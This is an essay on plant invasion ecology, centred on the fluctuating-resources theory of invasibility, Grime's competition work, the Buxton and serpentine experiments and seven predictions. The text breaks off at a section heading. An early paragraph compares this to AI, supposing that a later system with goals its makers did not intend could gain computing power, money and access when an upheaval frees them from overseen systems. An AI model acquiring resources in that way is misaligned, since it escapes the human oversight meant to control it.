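# Disturbance and fluctuating resources as openings for invaders, in ecology and in the AI transition

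## Background: communities, limiting resources and newcomers

In ecology, an invasion occurs when a species establishes itself in a community where it did not live before. Most arrivals fail. Seeds land in a meadow every year and die, often because the plants already there use the light, water and nutrients that the seedlings need. Ecologists have long noticed that newcomers do better after a fire, heavy grazing or an influx of nutrients. Davis, Grime and Thompson (2000) built a general theory on that observation in *Fluctuating resources in plant communities*. They proposed that a plant community becomes easier to invade whenever the amount of unused resources in it rises.

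The same reasoning may apply to artificial intelligence. Suppose the first AI systems behave as their makers intend and work under human oversight, and that they and the organisations running them hold most of the computing power, money and access an AI system needs to act. A later system with goals its makers did not intend may then find few resources available. This protection lasts only while the earlier systems keep hold of those resources, and an upheaval that freed some of the resources could give the later system an opening. The comparison depends on whether computing power and money behave enough like light and nitrogen, which is a separate question.

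### How residents hold newcomers down

A community is the set of species living together at a site. Ecologists disagree about what else the word should mean. In *Is a community still a community?*, Stroud, Bush and colleagues (2015) collected definitions from 100 professors, students and other ecologists. About 82% of the answers mentioned place or time, 52% required the species to interact, and 37% included every species at the site. Stroud and colleagues recommend keeping interaction in the definition. They also point out that researchers usually draw a community's boundaries themselves. How they do this in practice has received little attention, according to *How do Empirical Metacommunity Ecologists (not) Define Local Communities*. (A metacommunity is a group of communities linked by the movement of species between them.) In work on plant invasions, the community is usually just the plants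 of one field, stretch of prairie or experimental plot. A species already established there is a resident, and one that enters from outside is an invader.

Plants of very different kinds all need light, water, mineral nutrients and room. A resource is limiting when plants would grow more if they had more of it. In a dry grassland the limiting resource is often water, and on a forest floor it is often light. Davis and colleagues note that worldwide it is often nitrogen or phosphorus. More of a resource that is already plentiful does little for residents or newcomers.

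In *Evidence for the Existence of Three Primary Strategies in Plants*, the British ecologist J. Philip Grime (1977) deliberately defined competition narrowly, as the tendency of neighbouring plants to use the same unit of light, water, nutrient or space. For example, a nitrate ion that one root absorbs is no longer available to the root beside it. The definition covers only this mechanism and excludes other reasons a plant may do worse than its neighbour, such as a grazing animal that prefers its leaves.

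Much of this competition happens underground. Grime describes a 1958 pot experiment in which Donald grew two pasture grasses, *Lolium perenne* (perennial ryegrass) and *Phalaris tuberosa*. Partitions above and below the soil allowed the two to compete with their shoots alone, their roots alone, both, or neither. On well-fertilised soil, ryegrass had a clear advantage, which came from its shoots and roots together. Grime interprets this to mean that a plant needs a fast supply of water and nutrients to build the leaves that shade its neighbours, so root competition may decide the outcome early, before the shading becomes visible.

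Competition can eliminate a species entirely. Grime and Mahmoud grew three grasses alone and in pairs: tall oat-grass (*Arrhenatherum elatius*), which often dominates productive meadows, a bent grass of middling soils, and sheep's fescue (*Festuca ovina*), which grows only on poor ones. Grown alone in productive conditions, the oat-grass yielded twice as much as the bent and about seven times as much as the fescue. In pairs under the same conditions, the fescue died out beside either of the other two, and the bent died out beside the oat-grass. On soil low in nitrogen all three yielded less, but the fescue competed no better and had no detectable effect on its neighbours. Grime concluded that plants of infertile ground persist by enduring scarcity, and that competition matters less there than the poverty of the soil itself. A newcomer can therefore fail on infertile ground even when it has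 almost no neighbours.

An invader usually faces a harder contest than the grasses in those pots, because it arrives as a seed among adults. *Niche tradeoffs, neutrality, and community structure* (Tilman, 2004) proposes that an invader establishes only if it survives chance deaths while growing to maturity on the resources that established species leave unconsumed. It can succeed if more resources are left or if enough seeds arrive that a few survive. This theory belongs to a longer line of work on competition for limiting resources, which Ryabov and Blasius (2011) trace back through Tilman's books and papers of the early 1980s to MacArthur in 1972.

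Fargione, Brown and Tilman (2003), in *Community assembly and invasion*, added species to prairie grassland and found that the residents, by consuming resources, held back the establishment and growth of newcomers with similar patterns of resource use. Invaders also succeeded less often in more diverse grassland, which fits the common explanation that a richer mixture of species uses space and soil nutrients more completely. Meiners, Cadenasso and Pickett (2004) warn against generalising from such results, since many invasion experiments are short and competition is only one of the forces that shape a community. Grazing animals and diseases can kill a newcomer that has enough light. Resident plants sometimes help newcomers. Davis and colleagues cite a coastal prairie in California where a native shrub that adds nitrogen to the soil made it easier for exotic species to invade.

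### One patch of turf

The plants in a square metre of old meadow on fertile soil can lose and later regain their ability to keep out new species. While the turf is closed, grass leaves intercept most of the light before it reaches the ground, and roots fill the upper soil. If a seed of a new species germinates in spring, the seedling uses up the seed's reserves and dies in the shade.

When a burrowing animal throws up a mound of earth, it buries the turf and kills the shoots underneath. Sunlight now falls on bare soil, and rain that the old roots would have drawn up stays in the ground. The dead plants also release nutrients in the two stages that Grime describes for vegetation killed where it stands, first a quick loss of dissolved substances and then slow decay. Rainfall and sunlight are the same as before, but the residents take up less, so resource availability, meaning supply minus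 uptake, has risen. Davis and colleagues give burrowing animals as an example of how small, frequent damage can create patches of unused resources inside an otherwise intact community.

Several kinds of plant can colonize the patch. The grasses around its edge spread sideways into it, above and below ground, as strong competitors typically do. Seeds of resident species may already lie in the soil. Other seeds blow in or arrive on an animal's coat, and some of these may belong to a species that has never grown in the meadow. Fast-growing annuals often do well at first. Grime calls plants of fertile, frequently disturbed ground ruderals. They are small, grow quickly and tend to put a large share of the year's production into seed. Over the following seasons, perennials grow taller than them, and roots fill the soil again.

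The invasion window is the time between the rise in unused resources and their recapture. A seed that lands after the window has closed gets as little light as the seed that died in the first spring. A plant that became established while the window was open may persist as a resident, because it now has its own canopy and roots.

Bare ground alone may not be enough to favour invaders. *Disentangling the mechanisms underpinning disturbance-mediated invasion* describes a microbial experiment that separated two effects of a disturbance, the influx of resources and the opening of habitat. The influx favoured the invaders, but opening the habitat made no difference. Residents were still present elsewhere in the population and competed for the vacant habitat on the same terms as the invaders. A microbial culture is very different from a meadow, but the residents at the edge of a mound are in a similar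 position, since they can also colonise the gap.

The resources that become available also depend on how the turf was lost. Mowing and grazing remove plant material from the patch, so the ground gains light but loses the nutrients in the leaves. Frost, drought and herbicide leave the dead plants to rot in place, which returns their nutrients to the soil.

### Disturbance, pulses and human interference

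Grime separated two kinds of limit on vegetation. Stress restricts production, as shade, cold and poor soil do. Disturbance destroys plant biomass, wholly or in part. He listed both human and non-human causes of disturbance: grazers, disease, trampling, mowing, ploughing, wind, frost, drying out, erosion and fire. A mound thrown up by an animal and a furrow cut by a plough are both disturbances, and they differ for a seedling in how much biomass they destroy and which resources they free.

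Other authors use "disturbance" more loosely, sometimes for almost any human interference with a site. This groups together events with different effects. A farmer who spreads fertiliser on a meadow destroys nothing in doing so, and a walker with seeds stuck to a boot brings in new arrivals without harming a plant. Even careful ecologists disagree about what counts. In their 1992 review, *Disturbance, Diversity, and Invasion*, Hobbs and Huenneke count nutrient addition as a disturbance, along with fire, grazing and soil disturbance. Under Grime's definition, nutrient addition is a rise in resource supply. A short-lived rise is a resource pulse. An unusually wet year brings a pulse of water, and a flood may bring a pulse of nutrients while also ripping out some of the plants.

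The distinction between stress and disturbance matters for drought, which can make a community harder or easier to invade depending on its severity. A mild drought is a stress. It leaves less water in the soil for all plants, and in experiments by Davis and his colleagues, herbaceous communities became harder to invade while it lasted. A drought severe enough to kill residents is a disturbance, and they point out that the gaps it leaves may make the community easier to invade, though only once the rain returns. They suspect that these opposite effects have confused earlier attempts at a general theory.

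A single event also differs from a disturbance regime, which is the usual type, frequency and intensity of disturbance at a site. A prairie that burns every few years has fire as part of its regime, and many of its plants have survived fires before. Another fire may change the prairie less than bringing in cattle or putting out every fire for a long period would.

### Native and exotic newcomers

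Exotic species, unlike native ones, come from outside the region, and much of the literature on invasions covers only them because they cause most of the public alarm. Davis and colleagues, following the ecologist Michael Huston, argue that the same basic processes let an exotic plant in and let a native shrub spread into an old field. They cite a 1995 comparison, by a group that included Thompson, which found exotic invaders and native colonisers functionally indistinguishable. If they are right, researchers can study invasion in a field experiment by sowing native species that are absent from the plot. The argument is about how a plant gets in and doesn't address how much harm it does afterwards.

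### Three factors that decide an invasion

Davis and colleagues name three influences on whether an invasion happens. One is propagule pressure, the number of seeds or individuals that arrive and how often they come. Another is the set of traits the newcomer brings, such as its growth rate or its tolerance of cold. The last is invasibility, how susceptible the site is at the time. They take the scheme from Lonsdale (1999), in *Global Patterns of Plant Invasions and the Concept of Invasibility*, who showed with a very simple model why a count of exotic species says little about any one of them:

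$$E = I \times S$$

Here $E$ is the number of exotic species in a region, $I$ is the number introduced and $S$ is the proportion that survive. If one region receives 1,000 exotic species and 1% survive, while another receives 100 and 10% survive, both end up with ten. But an introduced species is ten times as likely to survive in the second region.

Even a known survival rate would not isolate invasibility. Lonsdale splits $S$ into four rates multiplied together:

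$$S = S_v \times S_h \times S_c \times S_m$$

$S_v$ stands for survival of competition from the native vegetation, $S_h$ for survival of herbivores and disease, $S_c$ for survival of chance events such as a badly timed drought, and $S_m$ for survival of a poor match with the climate or habitat. Disturbance raises $S_v$ by weakening the resident vegetation. But $S_v$ is also higher when the newcomer is a strong competitor, even if the site has not changed.

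People released 466 pasture species into the savannas of northern Australia. Almost all were originally from savannas, and they were chosen mostly for vigour and hardiness. About 13% became weeds, compared with roughly 0.1% expected from a random assortment of introduced species. The high rate reflects the choice of species rather than unusually open savannas. In Lonsdale's worldwide comparison, savannas were among the least invaded habitats, and Australian savannas were much less invaded than African ones.

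Lonsdale's data covered 184 sites around the world, and many of the patterns in them have more than one possible explanation. The exotic share of the flora in nature reserves was about half that elsewhere. Reserves may suffer less disturbance, which would make them harder to invade, or fewer exotic seeds may reach them. In 52 national parks in the United States and South Africa, parks with more visitors had more exotic species, even after he allowed for the number of native species. The visitors may carry seeds, or they may trample the vegetation. He estimated that propagule pressure could be involved in at most 56% of the variation in exotic species numbers, because features of the sites and of the native species could explain part of the same variation.

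The confusion is worst in studies of disturbance, because people tend to bring seeds to the places they disturb. According to *The intermediate disturbance hypothesis and plant invasions* (2012), communities are most open to invasion early in their recovery from a disturbance, when resources and chances to colonise are high, and human transport of species strengthens the trend. Weeds might grow along a roadside because the ground was broken, because traffic carried in seeds, or both. An experimenter can separate these causes by sowing the same number of seeds of the same species in disturbed and undisturbed plots, which holds arrivals and traits constant so that only the state of the plot varies.

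## 1958 to 1999: from disturbed ground to the first factorial field experiments

In 1958 the British ecologist Charles Elton published *The Ecology of Invasions by Animals and Plants*. He argued that communities with few species lose their balance more easily than rich ones and are more vulnerable to invaders. His examples were oceanic islands and fields planted with a single crop. Davis and colleagues also cite the book as an early source for the idea that disturbance helps newcomers. A wheat field fits both explanations because it holds one species and has recently been ploughed, so the presence of weeds there is not evidence for one explanation over the other.

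Levine and D'Antonio (1999), in *Elton Revisited*, reviewed the evidence gathered since then and pointed out another ambiguity. Elton was mostly interested in invaders that did great harm, and he did not clearly separate invasibility, which is how easily newcomers establish, from how much damage they do afterwards. Island species often suffer more from invaders than mainland species do, but earlier reviewers had concluded that there were too few data to say whether intact island communities are easier to enter.

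### The equilibrium view

Ecological theory of the 1960s and 1970s offered a reason why Elton might be right. The American ecologist Robert MacArthur and others imagined species arranged along a range of resources, as seed-eating birds might be arranged by the size of seed they eat. Each species uses part of the range, its niche. The more species there are, the less of the range they leave unused, and the harder it is for another to fit in. Davis and colleagues quote a late version of this view from J. D. Thompson, who wrote in 1991 that an invader needs "advantageous properties not held by pre-existing species".

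Mathematical models pointed the same way. Most of them used the Lotka–Volterra equations, which in their usual form for competing species are:

$$\frac{dN_i}{dt} = r_i N_i\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j \alpha_{ij}N_j}{K_i}\right)$$

Here $N_i$ is the abundance of species $i$, $r_i$ is its maximum growth rate and $K_i$ is the abundance it would reach alone. The coefficient $\alpha_{ij}$ measures how strongly one individual of species $j$ slows the growth of species $i$, compared with one more individual of species $i$. As Levine and D'Antonio describe the method, the ecologist Ted Case assembled model communities of different sizes, usually with random interaction strengths, and discarded the unstable ones. He then added a new species to each stable community. He counted a community as invasible if the new species was still present once the abundances had settled again.

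The more residents there were, the smaller the share of communities that Case's newcomers could invade. The equation shows part of the reason. While a newcomer is still rare, it increases only if

$$\sum_j \alpha_{ij}N_j^{*} < K_i$$

where the sum runs over the residents and $N_j^{*}$ is the abundance at which each has settled. Adding residents tends to raise the left-hand side. Case also found that newcomers often failed in rich communities even when they competed as well as the residents did. He put this down to priority effects: the same species can settle into more than one stable combination, and those that start out abundant tend to stay so.

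These results apply to communities already at equilibrium. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a newcomer could reach 100 individuals alone, and that two resident species are stable at 80 and 60, each with a competition coefficient of 0.8. The residents' weighted sum is 112, which exceeds 100, so the newcomer declines. If a burrowing animal then kills half of each resident population, the sum falls to 56 and the newcomer can increase until the residents recover. Case's procedure never produced such an opening, because he introduced newcomers only at equilibrium. Levine and D'Antonio objected that natural communities rarely reach that state. They also repeated the ecologist Michael Crawley's point that knowing why an invader persists at equilibrium does not explain how it got in.

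### Johnstone's invasion windows

In 1986 I. M. Johnstone published *Plant Invasion Windows*, subtitled "a time-based classification of invasion potential". As Davis and colleagues quote him, he held that a plant invades when something removes a barrier that had kept it out. *Naturalization and invasion of alien plants* traces the use of the barrier concept for biological migrations to the botanist de Candolle in 1820. Johnstone contributed a classification of invasions by time, so that ecologists would ask when a community was open as well as which communities were.

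A species might fail to establish in closed turf for twenty years, then succeed in the one spring after a severe drought has killed some of the grass. Someone who surveyed the meadow a year before the drought and again several years later could find almost the same soil and the same residents, plus one new species, and nothing in either survey would explain how it got established.

Johnstone's idea covers more than resources, since a barrier could also be a grazing animal that eats every seedling. This breadth is also a weakness, because if anything that keeps a plant out counts as a barrier, the idea fits every invasion but can't predict one until someone identifies the barrier. Randall Myster was more specific in a 1993 review of trees invading abandoned fields, where he wrote that windows of opportunity might open in a wet year and close in a drought. An ecologist can test such a claim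 by watering some plots and not others.

### Fertiliser, rain and digging on poor soils

According to *Plant invasions*, an international research programme called SCOPE spent the 1980s studying which species invade, which habitats they invade, and how people can manage the invaders. One way to learn which habitats are invaded is to compare them, but some ecologists instead began to alter patches of a single habitat. The most informative design is a factorial experiment, which includes every combination of the treatments. With disturbance and nutrients, for example, some plots receive neither, some receive one and some receive both, so the researcher can see whether the two together do more than either alone.

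In a study published in 1988, Richard Hobbs and L. Atkins disturbed the soil and added nutrients in several kinds of plant community in the Western Australian wheatbelt, and tracked the response of native and introduced annual plants. Davis and colleagues report that combining disturbance with added nutrients made the vegetation easier to invade. On poor soil, nutrients raised the diversity of both native and exotic species, and Hobbs and Atkins concluded that a shortage of nutrients had been limiting both groups. Their result is early experimental support for the view that natives and exotics enter a community by the same route.

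In California, ecologists concentrated on serpentine grassland, which grows on soil derived from serpentine rock. The soil is low in nutrients and unusually high in heavy metals. Hobbs and Mooney (1985), in *Community and population dynamics of serpentine grassland annuals*, gave these two properties as the reason non-native grasses had not invaded the outcrops, where many native forbs (broad-leaved herbs) and some perennial bunchgrasses grow.

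Fertiliser alone was enough to change this vegetation. *Effects of fertiliser addition and subsequent gopher disturbance* (1988) reports that grasses almost completely replaced the native forbs on plots of half a metre by one metre treated with slow-release fertiliser. Over the next few years the dead grass formed a heavy mulch, through which soft brome (*Bromus mollis*), an exotic grass, could establish but forbs mostly could not. In the second and third years pocket gophers, which are burrowing rodents, dug up some of the fertilised plots. This reduced the dominance of the grasses, and the native forbs returned.

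In 1990, Laura Huenneke and her colleagues published a study of individual nutrients in the same kind of grassland. When they added nitrogen, several exotic grasses invaded more successfully, and the researchers suggested that invasibility might depend directly on nutrient availability. The metals were still in the soil, so metals alone cannot have been keeping these grasses out. Until then, the soil may have held too little nitrogen for the grasses, or the resident plants may have been taking up the little there was. Ecologists had paid little attention to the second possibility in refuges like this, according to *Abiotic and biotic resistance to grass invasion* (2009). Only the second possibility involves competition with residents, so a nitrogen response on very poor soil is weaker evidence for competition than it first appears.

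In a further 1991 paper, on rainfall and gopher digging, Hobbs and Mooney reported that exotic grasses increased on the serpentine after wet years. Other researchers reported something similar from the Sonoran Desert that year. However, nobody can assign wet years at random, and a wet year may also lead plants to produce more seed, which would raise propagule pressure as well as resource supply. The later record at least makes coincidence less likely. In *Long-term data reveal complex dynamics in grassland*, Hobbs, Yates and Mooney reported 20 years of data from plots set up in 1983. Soft brome, listed there as *Bromus hordeaceus*, increased greatly after both of the period's major El Niño events, Pacific warmings that often bring heavy winter rain to California.

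Gopher mounds present a similar difficulty. In their 1985 paper, Hobbs and Mooney found that fewer seeds of the dominant species reached the mounds, because seeds did not travel far out of the closed vegetation. Species with taller flowering stalks were more likely to colonise. A mound therefore differs from the surrounding turf in the mixture of seeds it receives, as well as in having more light and bare soil. Either difference could explain why an unusual plant grows there.

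### The Buxton experiment

An experiment near Buxton, in Derbyshire, England, removed the uncertainty about seeds. The Unit of Comparative Plant Ecology at Sheffield University, where Grime and Thompson both worked, began it in 1990 as a study of climate change. *Changing the Climate of a Limestone Dale* (Buckland, Grime and colleagues, 1993) describes how the team altered the weather on the site, for example by warming the ground in winter and imposing drought in summer. The team also recreated a range of land uses to identify vulnerable plants and potential colonists.

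The site was unproductive grassland dominated mainly by sheep's fescue, the grass that had died out beside stronger competitors in Grime and Mahmoud's fertile pots. In each of 18 replicate plots, the team crossed a gradient of fertiliser with a gradient of disturbance, so that every plot contained a full matrix of conditions, from poor and undisturbed to rich and heavily disturbed. They applied these treatments every year. *Soil seed bank of an upland calcareous grassland* gives the range of fertiliser as 0 to 240 kg, presumably per hectare, of a product containing nitrogen, phosphorus and potassium. To create disturbance, the team opened gaps of different sizes in the turf, and mowed to different heights and at different times of year.

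Then they sowed the same seed mixture over all of it. The mixture contained 54 species of many kinds, none of which was growing at the site.

Burke and Grime (1996), in *An Experimental Study of Plant Community Invasibility*, analysed the early phase of the invasion in the parts of the experiment where they had cut gaps. The invaders' success depended strongly on the amount of bare ground and was greatest where disturbance coincided with fertiliser. Damage to the dominant residents, above all the fescue, was also important for seedling establishment. This finding links invasion to the residents' uptake of resources more closely than the Californian nitrogen response does.

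Some large-seeded species established fairly evenly across the matrix, while small-seeded ones depended more on disturbance. A likely reason is that a large seed has enough reserves to keep a seedling alive for a while in shade, whereas a seedling from a tiny seed soon needs light. If so, a patch of turf can be open to one species while closed to another. Burke and Grime also found that successful and unsuccessful invaders differed somewhat in their germination requirements and in where they already grew.

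The pattern was still visible in 1995, when the team measured how much ground the sown species covered. In the averages Davis and colleagues published for the 18 plots, cover was higher with more fertiliser and with more disturbance, and each strengthened the other's effect.

These results measure invasibility because the sowing was uniform. The number of species introduced, $I$ in Lonsdale's equation, was 54 everywhere. If 20 of them had survived in one corner of a plot and five in another, survival would have been four times as high in the first corner, and differences in arrivals or traits could not have explained the gap. Each plot also contained the whole matrix, so its corners shared a climate.

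Levine and D'Antonio warn that if an experimenter sows seeds and records only whether a community was invaded, the answer depends on how many seeds were sown, and with enough seeds every community may look invasible. They prefer to measure the proportion of seeds that succeed, provided that the seedlings are too sparse to interfere with one another. Cover reflects the size of the plants as well as their number, so fertiliser could have raised it simply by making the same plants larger. Burke and Grime's findings on early success make it unlikely that size was the whole explanation, but the design cannot show how much of the better survival came from weaker competition rather than, say, fewer slugs on bare soil.

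*Grassland invasions* reports that the team stopped altering climate, fertility and disturbance in 1996 and surveyed the plots again in 1999. Some invaders still matched the earlier pattern. Tall oat-grass and cock's-foot depended on the fertilised ground, ribwort plantain did better where there had been disturbance, and Yorkshire fog covered more ground where there had been both. But only one sown species, tor-grass (*Brachypodium pinnatum*), had expanded. The others had held steady, declined or disappeared. Tor-grass, a southern species near the northern limit of its British range, was most abundant where the team had neither fertilised nor disturbed the turf, and it apparently spread because management had stopped.

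Tor-grass is an exception to the idea that invaders need a flush of resources. It had been absent because its seeds had not reached the site, and once sown, it could dominate poor, closed ground. The 1995 cover measurements correctly showed where newcomers in general were doing best then, but they would have been a poor guide to which newcomer would matter four years later. Catford, Smith and colleagues, in *Traits linked with species invasiveness and community invasibility*, reached a related conclusion from a 20-year experiment that sowed 50 non-resident species into savannah plots. The traits linked with invasion varied with time, the stage of invasion and how invasion was measured.

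After a severe drought at Buxton in 1995, annuals recolonised the gaps from seed that had persisted in the soil. *Soil seed bank of an upland calcareous grassland* records large-seeded species, both native and introduced, as rare or absent in the soil after six years, so they had little chance of doing the same. A large seed seems to reduce a plant's need for disturbance but leaves it with few seeds in the soil for the next gap. Most of the buried seed belonged to small-seeded species native to the site, so when a gap opened, many of the seeds already there came from resident species.

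### Why surveys found no stable trait

While these experiments were under way, other ecologists kept looking for permanent features that separated invasible communities from resistant ones. Diversity was the obvious candidate after Elton, whose view implied that species-rich communities should contain fewer invaders. Most of the surveys that Levine and D'Antonio reviewed showed that they contained more.

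Some of the evidence for Elton's view came from a misleading measure. In 1986, Fox and Fox reported that exotics made up a smaller percentage of the flora in Australian reserves with more native plants. But that percentage falls as natives are added, even if the number of exotics stays the same. Ten exotics among 20 natives make up a third of the flora, and ten among 90 make up a tenth. When Levine and D'Antonio recalculated using the number of exotics, they found more exotics in shrubland sites with more native species, and native richness accounted for 77% of the variation. They found no relationship on heathland.

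Sowing experiments also gave conflicting results. Researchers who sowed California poppy into grassland found that it did better in the more diverse plots, partly because a grass that strongly suppresses it was more common in the less diverse ones. Tilman sowed 54 native species into Minnesota grassland and found that the more diverse plots were harder to invade. A simple nutrient explanation does not fit his result well, since plots with fewer nutrients were invaded more. Both studies used plots whose diversity varied naturally. When other researchers set the diversity themselves, invaders had less success in the more diverse plots in one field experiment, but weeds had more success in such plots in another.

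Levine and D'Antonio thought the surveys mostly reflected conditions that vary along with diversity. Moist, fertile or varied ground can support many native species and many exotic ones. Residents might still resist newcomers growing right beside them, but most surveys covered whole communities or landscapes, where differences in soil and disturbance could hide the effect. Surveys also record diversity after the invaders have arrived, so a site with few natives may have been easy to invade, or it may have lost its natives to an invader.

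Better measurements of soil and diversity would remove some of these problems, but they would not show when each invader got in. A botanist can count a meadow's species and measure its soil nitrogen, but will find little trace of the light that reached the ground for one season after a gopher dug there, or of the water left in the soil during a wet spring nine years earlier. Davis and colleagues suspected that this was why researchers had found so few consistent correlates of invasibility. Resources become available through many kinds of events, at irregular intervals, and an invasion follows only if seeds arrive at the right time. Two meadows with the same soil and the same number of species could therefore have different histories of invasion. In 2000, the three ecologists made fluctuations in resources the centre of a general theory.

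## 2000: the theory of fluctuating resources

The theory rests on Davis and colleagues' assumption that an invader will do better where the residents are not competing hard for the light, water and nutrients it needs. Davis had argued in 1998, with two other ecologists, that competition becomes less intense as the amount of unused resources grows. For example, if a soil holds more nitrate than the roots in it can absorb, the nitrate that one plant takes up has little effect on its neighbour's supply. Anything that leaves more of a limiting resource unused should therefore make a community easier to invade.

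Davis and colleagues acknowledged that parts of the theory had already been published. In 1999, for instance, a group led by Stohlgren had suggested that invasibility might depend closely on the availability of resources. Davis and colleagues claimed to be the first to combine resources, disturbance and changing conditions in one theory. They also considered it the first quantitative theory of invasibility, because it compares two amounts that ecologists can measure.

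### Supply minus uptake

Resource availability is the difference between those two amounts:

$$A = G - U$$

$G$ is gross supply, the amount of a limiting resource that reaches a site over some period. $U$ is uptake, the amount the residents take in over the same period. Both have the same units, such as grams of nitrogen per square metre per year.

Davis and colleagues drew a diagram with resource supply on the horizontal axis and uptake on the vertical axis. A diagonal line marks the points where uptake equals supply. On that line the resident species use everything, leaving nothing for a newcomer. Below the line some resources go unused, and a community becomes easier to invade the further it is from the line. A rise in supply moves the community to the right, and a fall in uptake moves it down. Both together move it furthest from the line.

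In this invented example, a closed meadow receives 10 units of nitrogen a year and its plants take up 9. Then a resource pulse raises supply to 14, a disturbance cuts uptake to 5, or both happen in the same year.

| State of the meadow | Supply (G) | Uptake (U) | Availability (A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed turf | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| Resource pulse | 14 | 9 | 5 |
| Disturbance | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| Pulse and disturbance | 14 | 5 | 9 |

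The pulse and the disturbance each raise resource availability from 1 to 5. Under the theory, they therefore open the meadow to invaders equally, even though the pulse feeds the grass and the disturbance destroys some of it.

In the table the two effects add up, whereas at Buxton fertiliser and disturbance strengthened each other. This is probably because resident plants take up some of the added resources, and intact turf takes up more than damaged turf. Intact turf might take up 3 of the 4 extra units, so that availability rises only from 1 to 2. Damaged turf might take up just 1, so that availability rises from 5 to 8. Davis and colleagues allow for this when they specify that supply must rise faster than the residents can take it up.

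Two sites can have the same availability for different reasons. A poor hillside that receives 1.5 units and whose sparse plants take up 0.5 has 1 unit to spare, the same as the closed meadow. The meadow's residents take 90% of the supply, so a newcomer there faces heavy competition, while on the hillside the main problem is the soil, as Grime had argued for infertile ground in general. A disturbance that removed every plant would free 9 units on the meadow but only half a unit on the hillside.

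Availability must also be assessed separately for each resource. Fertiliser may leave more nitrogen unused, but the taller grass it produces leaves less light near the ground, and a small seedling may need the light more. *Soil nutrient limitation and natural enemies promote the establishment of alien species* describes the theory as widely accepted, but also cites studies in which extra nutrients seemed to suppress exotic plants. The loss of light is one possible reason for those results.

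### A condition that changes

Since resource supply and uptake both vary, a community's invasibility should vary too. Davis and colleagues thought ecologists had been asking misleading questions, such as "Why do species-rich communities repel invasions?", which they credited to a 1990 paper by Case. The question implies that resistance is a lasting property of the community. Davis and colleagues thought many communities become easier or harder to invade from year to year, and even within a year, so successful invasions should come in episodes.

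Under this theory, unlike in the equilibrium view, a newcomer does not need an ability that the residents lack. If a flood or a pest outbreak leaves resources unused, a newcomer that closely resembles the residents may get in simply because its seeds arrived at the right time.

Some openings may last, however. *Invasion triangle*, a framework for organising the causes of invasion, notes that a site may always have unused resources because the residents never use some resource that a newcomer can. For example, a meadow of shallow-rooted plants might leave deep water untouched for decades. The formula covers this case because availability is above zero, even though it doesn't fluctuate. Davis and colleagues wrote of "many" communities, not all, so a permanent opening is an exception to their account of how openings usually arise.

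Davis and colleagues suggest measuring these changes by the probability that an arriving seed establishes and survives, which is close to the measure Levine and D'Antonio preferred. Another option is the increase in the invaders' biomass or cover over a fixed period, with propagule pressure held at a known level. Either measure works for comparing one meadow in two years, as well as two meadows in the same year.

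The formula also covers several predictions about global change. Some ecologists expected extra carbon dioxide to help invaders because plants would use water more efficiently, reducing their uptake and leaving more water in the soil. Others expected higher rainfall or nitrogen pollution to help invaders by increasing the supply of water or nitrogen.

### Water, oak seedlings and drought

Fertiliser experiments mostly concern nutrients, but Davis had also studied water, in infertile grassland in central North America. In *Survival, growth, and photosynthesis of tree seedlings competing with herbaceous vegetation*, Davis, Wrage and colleagues (1999) examined how season-long wet and dry spells affected competition between oak seedlings and the plants around them, at different levels of light and nitrogen. They varied the water supply and the surrounding plants' uptake independently. They reported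 that the seedlings' success depended critically on how much water was available, whether the extra came from greater supply or from less use by competitors. This experiment comes closer to a direct test of the theory than a survey after a wet year, because it separates the formula's two terms, supply and uptake.

Drought shows why supply and uptake need to be considered separately. To use invented figures again, a grassland receives 10 units of water in an ordinary year and its plants take up 9. In a mild drought it receives 7 and they take up 6.8, so availability falls from 1 to 0.2 and the grassland is harder to invade. When normal rain returns, availability goes back to 1. In a severe drought supply drops to 3, and the plants take up nearly all of it until many of them die. The following year supply returns to 10, but the surviving plants can take up only 4, so availability rises to 6.

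### The seven predictions

Davis and colleagues ended with seven predictions:

1. Places where the supply of resources fluctuates strongly are easier to invade than places where it is steady.
2. A site is easier to invade in the period just after supply rises abruptly or uptake falls abruptly.
3. Invasibility rises after disturbances, diseases and pest outbreaks that add resources or reduce the residents' capture of them.
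4. It rises when a long interval separates an increase in supply from the residents' capture of the resources.
5. It rises after people introduce grazing animals, particularly where the community is rich in nutrients.
6. The number of species in a community has no necessary relationship with its invasibility.
7. The average productivity of a community has no general relationship with its invasibility.

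The predictions about fluctuation and timing follow from the idea that residents need time to adjust. Their uptake can rise until it nearly matches a steady supply, but when supply jumps, some of it goes unused until they catch up. Grazing reduces uptake because animals eat leaves that intercept light, and the grazed plants then grow more slowly. The effect is probably larger on rich ground, as on the invented meadow, because the residents there were already using more.

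Davis and colleagues expect a disturbance to help invaders only if it increases resource availability. If an experimenter digs up a plot and no new species becomes established, defenders of the theory can answer that the digging freed no resources a seedling could use. This is a fair answer if someone measured the light, water and nutrients in the plot, but without those measurements it would excuse any failed prediction.

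### Diversity and productivity

The sixth prediction contradicts Elton's view that communities with more species resist invaders better. Davis and colleagues reason that, whether there are five species or forty, residents can use almost all of a steady supply of resources and can leave much of a widely fluctuating one unused. Lonsdale and others had found more exotic species where there were more native ones. Davis and colleagues suggest that diversity itself has no direct effect on this pattern, which arises because diverse vegetation tends to grow on nutrient-poor ground, and such ground responds more strongly when people add nutrients.

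Still, there are good reasons to expect diversity to matter. A varied mixture of species can use resources more fully. *Sampling and Complementarity Effects of Plant Diversity on Resource Use* adds that a larger group of species is more likely to include a very strong competitor. In the formula, either effect would raise uptake and reduce availability. Most small-scale grassland experiments have found diverse plots harder to invade, although a number have not. Shea and Chesson (2002), in *Community ecology theory as a framework for biological invasions*, also concluded that high diversity should produce resistance. Like Levine and D'Antonio, they thought outside factors might explain the conflicting field results.

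The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because the prediction is only that diversity and invasibility have no *necessary* relationship. Adding species to a plot may well raise resource uptake while supply stays the same. But the more diverse of two meadows is not necessarily harder to invade if it floods every few years and the other does not. In an enclosure experiment with added nutrients and salt, *Timing is everything* found no relationship between diversity and invasibility. Invasibility did rise with chlorophyll concentration, a proxy for resources, but the evidence for that increase was borderline.

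Productivity is the amount of plant growth a site supports. A productive meadow usually has a dense canopy and intense competition, so it is closed to invaders most of the time but may open suddenly when something damages the turf. A desert is usually too dry for newcomers, but they may establish in an unusually wet year. Average productivity is therefore a poor guide to how often either place is open. Davis and colleagues also cite a 1999 analysis that found no consistent relationship between productivity and the intensity of competition.

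A prediction that two things are unrelated is hard to confirm, because poor data can also fail to show a relationship. If careful studies in many kinds of vegetation kept finding the same correlation, that would be strong evidence against it.

### Seeds that come too late, and animals that fight

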